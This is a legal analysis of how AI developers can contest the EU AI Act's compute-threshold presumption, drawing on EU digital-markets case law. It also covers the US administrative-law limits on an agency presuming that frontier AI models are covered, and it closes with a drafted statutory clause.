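A general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer must send a notification within two weeks and can include its arguments against the presumption.

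The developer should include any benchmark results it has. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that might affect the model's abilities, such as its design, training data and tools. Many developers will have to notify before training starts, when there is no model to test. They can submit forecasts instead, for example by extending the trend in performance across a series of smaller models.

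The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can more easily rebut the presumption than one at 10^26. It also compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, scored about 14 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capability index. A developer notifying the Commission of a similar model today would have a strong argument that it does not match the most advanced models.

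A developer cannot keep its model out of the upper tier by citing safety measures. If it has trained the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, the Commission will count that training towards the developer's duty to reduce risks, but will still treat the model as posing those risks. This is sensible, particularly for open-weight models, because users can undo such training.

Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft of its decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance because further training has made the model much more capable. The Commission can reverse its decision if the developer gave it misleading information.

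| Situation | When the upper-tier duties start | How they can end under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission rejects the developer's arguments | When the model meets the legal condition | No procedure described |
| The Commission accepts them | When the model meets the legal condition, if it does so before the decision | When the Commission informs the developer |
| The developer fails to notify and the Commission designates the model | When the model met the legal condition, so the duties are backdated | No procedure described |
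| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the developer | Reassessment, at the earliest after six months |

If a model's compute passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and the Commission accepts the developer's arguments on 1 June, the developer has upper-tier duties for three months, even if the model never had high-impact capabilities. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision. A developer that fails to notify the Commission has the same duties from the same date and also risks a fine.

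Because the Commission accepts that the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" will rise, the developer of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months, giving new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. But the guidelines describe no such request for a developer whose model passed 10^25 FLOP and who failed to rebut the presumption, even if the model has since fallen far behind. That developer could ask a court to annul the rejection of its rebuttal, but EU courts normally judge a decision on the facts as they were when the Commission made it.

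### How strong a rebuttal has to be

The Commission took much of its approach to rebuttal from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose digital services connect businesses with consumers. The AI guidelines repeat a DMA sentence on the burden of proof almost word for word. They also adopt the DMA's test of whether a company has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

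The EU courts interpreted that test in a case about TikTok. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU for three years. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, met these thresholds, and TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. ByteDance argued that it still should not count as a gatekeeper, and sued when the Commission disagreed.

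The General Court ruled against Bytedance in *Bytedance v European Commission* (2024). It held that the company bears the burden of proof and must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. Raising doubts is not enough, but the company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and the Commission would be wrong to demand that.

The court also held that a company can rebut a presumption based on figures with other kinds of evidence, if that evidence relates directly to what the law presumes. Otherwise, a company that had met the user thresholds for three years could never show that its position was less secure than the law presumes. The same reasoning would prevent the Commission from dismissing benchmark results or an explanation of a model's design just because they are not about compute.

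ByteDance's EU turnover was below the DMA's €7.5 billion threshold, but this alone did not rebut the presumption, because a worldwide market value of €75 billion also suffices and ByteDance's was higher. If low turnover were enough for rebuttal, the presumption would hold only for companies that exceeded both figures. The court did allow low turnover as a supporting argument. Similarly, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP probably could not rebut the AI Act's presumption just by showing that few businesses use the model. The Commission can, however, consider the number of business users when it designates a smaller model.

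ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. According to *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard and require arguments to be "genuinely compelling". Biondi thinks that if a company presents such arguments, the Commission cannot reject them without opening a market investigation. The judges follow these opinions in about four cases out of five and should rule in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

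Even if the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi, it is unclear whether the same standard applies to AI. The General Court relied on two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". Article 52(2) of the AI Act, which lets developers contest the presumption, contains "exceptionally" but not "manifestly". The Commission added "manifestly" in its guidelines, but it cannot use guidelines to make the test stricter than the Act. A developer could therefore argue for a lower standard.

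The Commission can fairly answer that Article 52(2) requires the developer to "demonstrate" that its model does not present systemic risks, which sounds harder than calling a presumption into question. ByteDance argued that the DMA contains two separate tests of this kind and that the General Court had merged them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*. The distinction matters under the DMA because a company that calls the presumption into question only gets an investigation, which could still go against it. The AI guidelines describe no such intermediate stage, so the Commission accepts or rejects the developer's arguments in a single decision. A court would probably set a demanding standard for AI developers, but the TikTok judgment does not establish exactly how demanding.

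### Users that Zalando could not separate

A developer may instead dispute whether its model exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The closest case involves an online clothes shop and another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA already applies to an AI service in this way. Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026.

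Zalando sells its own products alongside those of other sellers, and only people who had seen information from the other sellers counted towards the threshold. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando estimated from the other sellers' share of sales that around 30 million counted. The dispute over this number decided whether Zalando was above the threshold.

Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' information. When Zalando and another seller offered the same product, they shared a page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as size. The General Court held in September 2025 that the Commission could treat all 83 million visitors as having seen the information, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). Zalando appealed that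 November. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists its grounds, including that the court wrongly presumed what users had seen and reversed the burden of proof.

If the judgment stands, it could hurt an AI developer with poor records. Suppose a developer's chips performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations while training a new model and answering users' questions. The operations used to answer questions do not count towards the threshold, but the developer did not record how many there were. The Commission could argue, as it did about Zalando's visitors, that it may count them all.

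The developer has a better reply than Zalando had, because it can estimate its training compute directly with the architecture method, while a seller's share of sales is weak evidence of how many people saw its products. If the estimate is 8 × 10^24, the developer should be able to stay below the threshold. If it refuses to provide its parameter and token counts, the Commission's argument becomes much stronger, because a company that could separate the figures but won't deserves less sympathy than one that can't.

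### Compute that a developer does not disclose

In Zalando's case, the Commission started from a total of 83 million users. The Commission has no such total for a laboratory that publishes nothing about its training, so the judgment does not allow it to presume from silence alone that the laboratory exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would need other evidence, such as an outside estimate.

In *TikTok Technology v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted outside estimates of user numbers. The Commission charges very large platforms an annual supervision fee based on how many users each has. Companies counted their users in different ways, and some kept their methods confidential, so the Commission used data from two analytics companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own figures. The court disagreed because the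 fee rules let the Commission use the company's data, information it has requested or "any other information available", and do not rank these sources.

This helps the Commission less with AI models, for two reasons. First, the AI Act's rules on the presumption contain no similar list of permitted sources. Second, the court pointed out that the fee depends on how each platform compares with the others, so the absolute numbers did not matter. If an analytics company overestimated every platform's users by 50 percent, each platform's share of the total would stay the same. With a fixed threshold, the same error could change the result. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to have used 1.2 × 10^25 and would wrongly enter the upper tier.

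The Commission could probably still rely on an outside estimate if its whole range was above the threshold, as it is for Grok 4. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 accurate only to within a factor of three would be much weaker evidence, because its range extends below the threshold. For such a model, the Commission would do better to request the figures and fine the developer if it did not answer. It could also designate the model under Annex XIII.

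Whichever power it used, the Commission would have to explain its decision properly. In June 2026, the General Court annulled the Commission's designation of Facebook Marketplace under the DMA. According to kanzlei.biz's *EuG* (2026), the Commission had not adequately explained why Marketplace still connected enough businesses with consumers after later changes to the service. The judgment had little practical effect because the Commission had withdrawn the designation a year earlier, as Euronews reported in *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). But the judgment suggests that the Commission could lose a case about a model if it cited an estimate and ignored the developer's evidence that the estimate was out of date.

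### A counting method in the wrong legal form

TikTok won its case about the fee anyway, and Meta won a parallel case about Facebook and Instagram. To treat every company alike, the Commission had written a single method for counting users and attached it to each company's fee decision. The court allowed the single method but ruled that the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the Council can block. The DSA requires the Commission to set out its method for calculating the fees in such an act, and the user count was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee.

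De la Vega (2025), in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, highlights the court's view that the method was in character a general document meant for all providers. By attaching it to individual decisions, the Commission had avoided the checks that apply to general rules. Because the companies did owe a fee, the court kept the annulled decisions in effect while the Commission fixed the problem. It allowed at most 12 months after the judgments became final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Digital Services Act* (2025).

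The Commission's general method for counting training compute is in an annex to the guidelines, so neither Parliament nor the Council could block it. Because the annex binds nobody, a developer probably could not challenge it directly and would have to wait until the Commission used it in a decision about that developer's model.

Such a challenge would be pointless for a developer whose model is above the threshold under any reasonable method. It could succeed in a closer case, such as a developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data, of which it kept a tenth. Under the annex, all of this compute counts, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If only the samples that the developer kept counted, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

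The Act refers to computation "used for its training", and the developer could argue that it did not use the discarded samples for training. The Commission could reply that the developer needed them to find the good ones. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the Commission could not win by citing the annex as if it were law. If the Commission lost, the court would have less reason to keep the decision in effect than it had in the fee cases, because this developer might owe no upper-tier duties.

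The Commission has an answer to the fee judgments. The DSA requires a delegated act for the method of calculating fees, but makes one optional for the method of counting users when the Commission designates platforms. The General Court upheld Zalando's designation even though, as a Zalando spokesperson complained to Euronews (2025), there was no common method for counting users. At least under the DSA, the Commission can therefore apply a threshold without first adopting a detailed method. The annex is also less rigid than the fee method was, since developers may use any method that is accurate enough.

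The annex will therefore probably survive as guidance. In a close case, the Commission would have a stronger legal position if it explained why the Act itself requires each disputed item to count. A delegated act on how to count compute would strengthen its position further, provided it stayed within the powers the Act gives the Commission.

### How far user numbers resemble FLOP

All of these judgments are about users, who are easier to count than the operations used to train a model. Analytics companies can estimate a website's visitors every month, so an error in one month's figure can be corrected later. A developer usually trains a model once, on private computers, and outsiders cannot observe the training run afterwards. A court might give the Commission more freedom to rely on estimates because the Commission has little other evidence, or it might equally demand better evidence because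 the estimates are so uncertain.

The number of users is also a more direct measure of the risk being regulated than training compute is. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is a tenth of the EU's population, and a widely used website can spread illegal products or content to all its users. Training compute is only a proxy for a model's ability, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse proxy over time.

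This makes it harder to apply the AI Act's word "exceptionally". A company that has met every DMA threshold for three years is nearly always a gatekeeper, so it is reasonable to require compelling evidence if it claims to be an exception. The AI Act's presumption depends on a single figure that a developer needs to exceed only once. If Kumar and Manning's forecasts are roughly right, far more models will pass 10^25 FLOP than will stay close to the largest training run, so many developers above the threshold could truthfully say that their models do not match the most advanced ones. A court that held each of them to the standard set for ByteDance would be treating their situation as rare when it is common.

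## Limits on what a US agency may presume

The EU's legislators wrote the presumption at 10^25 FLOP into the AI Act itself. A US agency would need a statute authorizing it to presume that a model is covered when its status is unclear. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, shows what such a statute might allow.

When an agency reads an unclear phrase broadly, such as the bill's "designed for generality of output", federal courts decide for themselves what the phrase means. But they usually accept an agency's findings of fact, such as how much compute a laboratory used when it hasn't disclosed the amount, if the evidence reasonably supports them. State agencies, such as California's, work under their own states' administrative law.

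### Unclear wording

For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Lawyers call this Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. In *City of Arlington v. Federal Communications Commission* (2013), the Supreme Court held that courts should defer even when the statute was unclear about the extent of the agency's own power.

That case concerned a federal law that required cities to decide on applications for mobile phone antennas "within a reasonable period of time". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) presumed that a reasonable period was 90 days for an antenna on an existing tower and 150 days for anything else, though a city could show otherwise. Two Texas cities argued that the FCC had no authority to interpret that part of the law. The Supreme Court held that the FCC's general power to make rules under the Communications Act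 entitled it to deference on that point. An agency with similar powers over AI could then have announced a presumption about which models were covered, and a court would have asked only whether it was reasonable.

Chief Justice John Roberts dissented. Eleven years later, he wrote the majority opinion in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended Chevron deference. A fisheries agency had made herring boats pay for government-certified observers, at up to $710 a day, under a law that did not clearly allow it. The Court left the fee for lower courts to decide, but told them to find the best meaning of the law themselves. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies work, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". It held that a gap in a statute does not by itself show that Congress wanted the agency to fill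 it. Roberts added that deference is perhaps least appropriate when the doubt is about an agency's own power, the kind of doubt that a default for models whose coverage is unclear would raise.

Courts can still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since. An agency that published a careful definition of "foundation model" in the law's first year would therefore have a stronger case than one that announced a broad reading during a lawsuit.

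Congress can also give the decision to the agency. As an example, the Supreme Court cited a labour law that exempts certain domestic workers "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". With wording like that, a court checks that the agency stayed within its powers and gave good reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations of Law* confirms that courts still review such policy choices deferentially. When vaguer wording delegates a decision is less clear. A commentary on the Yale Journal on Regulation website found that the cases and statutes the Court cited offer less guidance than lawyers had hoped.

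*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses electric motors to illustrate the change. In 2010, the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute unclear and deferred to the department. A court today would decide which side had the better reading, unless it found that Congress had delegated the definition to the department.

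Agencies can still win such cases. In Bondi v. VanDerStok (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, because the words of the statute covered at least the kits that a buyer could quickly assemble. An agency could similarly issue a rule confirming that an ordinary chatbot model is a foundation model. A rule covering the coding model from the start of this report would be harder to defend, because that model does little besides write and explain code.

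An agency also needs legal authority to make technical adjustments. In September 2025, a federal appeals court struck down an Energy Department rule on calculating the fuel economy of electric cars, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), a conservative advocacy group. The court held that the department had no power to include one of the factors in the calculation. If an AI agency doubled every outside estimate of training compute to allow for error, a developer could likewise object that the agency had no power to do so.

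### When Congress has to be especially clear

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise power over a matter of great economic or political significance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an EPA plan for moving electricity generation away from coal.

The major questions doctrine looks more tenuous since *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled six to three that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports did not include imposing tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026). The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough.

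An AI agency should not rely much on that split, because all six justices refused to read a very large power into a general word. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Roberts also wrote that an emergency does not remove the need for clear authority. A company could use that argument against an action like the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

A default for uncertain models probably raises a major question only if it requires a lot of developers. If 100 developers each had to spend $50,000 on a filing, the total cost would be $5 million, a tiny amount compared with the more than $200 billion the government had collected from the tariffs. A default that barred developers from releasing uncertain models until the agency cleared them could affect a large part of the economy, and a court would expect Congress to have clearly authorised it.

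An agency could also run into legal trouble if it changes how it decides which models are covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for coverage. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test because a new kind of AI needs little compute. Despite the law's broad wording, a court might decide that Congress had not clearly authorised the wider coverage.

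### When the evidence is evenly balanced

Section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order", unless another statute provides otherwise. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "burden of proof" here means the burden of persuasion.

Andrew Ondecko had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and claimed benefits for black lung disease. The judge found the evidence on each side equally convincing and awarded benefits under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which favored the claimant in such cases. The mining company objected that the rule reversed the burden of proof. The department replied that section 556(d) requires the proponent only to produce some evidence, and leaves agencies free to decide who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

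The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. It found that by 1946 lawyers generally understood "burden of proof" to mean the duty to persuade, so the side seeking the order loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Otherwise each agency could choose its own rule, although Congress had passed the Administrative Procedure Act partly to make agency procedures more uniform.

Suppose the Commerce Department held a formal hearing to order a silent laboratory to comply, and the evidence was evenly balanced on whether the laboratory's model exceeded 10^26 operations. The department would lose because it would be the proponent of the order. If the law instead required the laboratory to apply for an exemption, the laboratory would be the proponent and would lose on the same evidence.

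Section 556(d) governs only formal hearings, mainly those where a statute requires the agency to decide "on the record". It doesn't apply to ordinary rulemaking, informal decisions or lawsuits. In a lawsuit over a civil penalty, the government normally has to prove its case anyway. Congress may not be able to avoid such lawsuits by letting the agency impose penalties itself, because the Supreme Court held in SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties.

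A developer might also quote a 1945 Senate report on the Administrative Procedure Act, though it is weaker support than it appears. According to the report, no agency may presume that the "status of any enterprise is unlawful or improper", but the Court called this passage imprecise and only marginally relevant to the burden of proof. Also, a company does nothing unlawful merely by being covered by a law.

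### Presuming high compute from high test scores

An agency can still presume one fact from another. In Ondecko's case, the judge also presumed that mining had caused the disease, because a regulation allowed that conclusion for any miner with black lung who had worked in the mines for at least ten years. The Court mentioned such presumptions without criticising them. They rest on a fact the claimant has proved, whereas the true doubt rule applied when the claimant had failed to prove the point.

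An agency may presume one fact from another only if the link between them is rational. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many cases about agencies, asks whether the first fact makes the second so probable that it is sensible to assume the second until someone disproves it. In National Mining Association v. Babbitt (1999), the court struck down a presumption that underground mining had caused any damage found in buildings within a certain angle of a mine. The angle showed where the ground might sink, but not that mining was the probable cause of a particular crack.

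A presumption that a high-scoring model used more than 10^26 operations would have a similar weakness. Among the five models in the earlier comparison that scored at least 146 on Epoch AI's index, it would have been right only about Grok 4. It might be right more often across the whole market, which includes more of the strongest American models, but it would be least reliable for efficient Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, which a regulator knows least about.

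The agency could instead use Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from benchmark scores. If those estimates are within a factor of five of the true figure 90 percent of the time, the agency would need an estimate of at least about 2.3 × 10^26 to have an 80 percent chance that the true figure exceeds 10^26. But Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, so a developer of one could cite Epoch AI's doubts about the method in court.

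Records of chip use would support a much better presumption. If a cloud company's logs show that a developer ran one training job on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, the job performed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations even at 18 percent utilisation, the low figure the Beam developers measured. An agency could reasonably presume that this model exceeded the threshold.

Even a valid presumption has limited effect in court. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally requires the other side to produce evidence against it but does not shift the burden of persuasion. Once the developer produced credible parameter and token counts, the government would have to prove that the true figure was higher. A developer would be likely to lose because of the presumption alone only if it produced no evidence.

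### Fair notice and penalties

An agency that changes its view of who a law covers cannot punish people for relying on its earlier view. In FCC v. Fox (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against two television networks over brief swearing and nudity. The FCC had fined ABC and its affiliated stations about $1.24 million under a stricter policy that it announced only after the broadcasts. The Court held that the networks had not had fair notice, but did not decide whether the policy itself was lawful.

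Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a violation carries a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that failed to publish a required report for 90 days could owe $90 million. If the Commerce Department had announced only on the 89th day that it presumed the Act covered such models, the developer would have a strong defence for the days before the announcement. That defence would be weak if the developer knew that its model had used 2 × 10^26 operations, because the figure in the statute would have given it enough notice.

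Under another rule, lenity, courts resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a person who wilfully violates an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. The power to issue these orders depends on the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model", so a court that found them seriously ambiguous might read them narrowly. It would then probably use the same reading in civil cases, because the Supreme Court has said that a statute with both criminal and civil uses should have one meaning. But lenity is a last resort, and the Court has not applied it consistently when companies challenge regulations.

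An agency can publish guidance without consulting the public, but guidance does not have the force of law. If officials treated a guidance document as binding, for instance by demanding a filing from every developer it described, a court could set it aside because the agency had skipped the notice and comment that a binding rule needs. The Commerce Department could therefore publish a list of signs that a model may be covered and invite developers to file, but it could not fine a developer merely for ignoring the list.

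### Lessons from wetlands

Landowners have faced similar uncertainty under the Clean Water Act, which prohibits filling in "the waters of the United States" without a permit but does not specify which wetlands count. A landowner who guesses wrong risks large daily fines or prosecution.

The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues the permits, will tell a landowner whether it considers a property covered. In Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes (2016), companies wanted to dig peat on land in Minnesota, and the Corps decided that the land was covered because of its connection to a river about 120 miles away. The Corps argued that the companies couldn't challenge this decision in court until they had applied for a permit or faced enforcement. The kind of permit they needed took an average of 788 days and more than $270,000 to obtain, and digging without one risked fines of up to $37,500 a day.

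The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the companies to sue immediately. A decision that land is not covered protects the owner from government enforcement for five years, so a decision that it is covered also has legal consequences. An AI agency that issued binding decisions on coverage would also have to defend them in court. If it only sent an opinion letter, the developer might be unable to sue and would have to choose between complying and risking a penalty.

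The Corps also offers a preliminary determination, in which it finds only that a property may contain protected waters. A landowner who accepts it goes through the permit process as if all those waters were protected. US practice therefore already includes a default for uncertain cases, but it depends on the landowner's consent. An AI agency could offer something similar to developers that would rather file than dispute how much compute they used.

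Sackett v. EPA (2023) concerned which wetlands the Clean Water Act covers. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building lot they had filled with dirt and gravel, and threatened fines of more than $40,000 a day. The agency claimed authority over wetlands with a "significant nexus" to larger waters, which it judged case by case. Five justices adopted a narrower test that requires a wetland to have a continuous surface connection to a protected water, partly because they found a vague test especially troubling in a law with criminal penalties.

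The Court could respond the same way to an AI law that covered models of "significant generality" and punished violations with prison. The comparison is incomplete, because the Court was also protecting the states' traditional control over land, which has no close equivalent in AI. The case also took too long to be a useful guide for AI disputes, since the couple won 16 years after the agency's order and a leading AI model can fall behind within a year.

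### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

The FCC could rely on a general power to make whatever rules were necessary to carry out its statute, but the FRONTIER Act grants no such power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow", and the text supports this. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, license outside assessors, define certain modifications, prescribe procedures for reports and raise the coverage thresholds. None of these powers lets the Under Secretary define a foundation model or presume how much compute a developer used.

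The Under Secretary's power over modifications comes closest. The bill counts the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" towards 10^26, and lets the Under Secretary set the criteria for a substantial modification. Broad criteria might bring more compute into the total. A developer could answer that the power covers only modifications to a frontier model, so the Under Secretary can't use it to decide whether a model has become one.

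The power over reporting procedures wouldn't help either, because it applies to reports that the bill already requires from frontier developers. A developer that denied being one could decline to file. The Commerce Department could still publish its interpretation, ask developers for their figures and refer cases to the attorney general. In court, a judge would interpret the definition without deferring to the department, and the government would have to prove how much compute the developer had used.

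The bill's emergency powers leave more room to act under uncertainty. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model for up to 45 days after a "preliminary determination" that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that insisted it had used only 9 × 10^25 operations could ask for a hearing, but courts could review the temporary order only on constitutional grounds unless a final order followed.

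At that hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not." If the department adopted that meaning, it could win even when the evidence about compute was evenly balanced. Greenwich Collieries would probably not prevent this, because Congress would have set the standard.

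### A clause that would authorise a default

Congress could authorise a default openly, and limit it to the inexpensive filing duty that the error-cost calculation supported. The following clause would do so:

> The Under Secretary may by regulation specify facts from which to presume that a foundation model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and must publish the evidence linking each fact to that conclusion. Within 60 days of receiving written notice that its model meets a specification, a developer, wherever located, must name a contact and file a compute estimate, unless it proves by a preponderance of the evidence that training used no more than 10^26 operations. The notice is final agency action and creates no liability for earlier conduct.

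| Objection | How the clause meets it |
|---|---|
| The agency has no power over coverage | It grants the power expressly |
| The issue is too important for an agency to decide without clear authority | The authority is clear and the only duty is to file |
| The agency may not reverse the burden of proof | Congress reverses it, as both section 556(d) and Rule 301 permit |
| The presumption is irrational | The agency has to publish its evidence, which a court can examine |
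| The developer had no warning | The duty follows written notice and a 60-day wait |
| The developer cannot challenge the decision | It can sue as soon as it receives the notice |

The words "wherever located" would also help rebut the presumption that American statutes apply only within the United States. The objection that Congress had delegated its own power to legislate would be weak, because Congress would have set the threshold and the duty itself. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a much broader delegation, which lets the FCC decide how much telephone companies pay into a fund for universal service.

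Reversing the burden of proof would do little harm to an honest developer, who would need the same estimate to rebut the presumption as to file. The government could not reverse the burden in a criminal trial, where it must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The clause deliberately excludes disputes about wording, so a court would still decide whether the coding model is a foundation model. Congress could give the agency that decision too by adding "as defined and delimited by regulations of the Under Secretary" to the definition. This would settle more cases without litigation, but it would also let an administration widen the law's coverage. A court would check only that the agency's definition was reasonable and within the statute.
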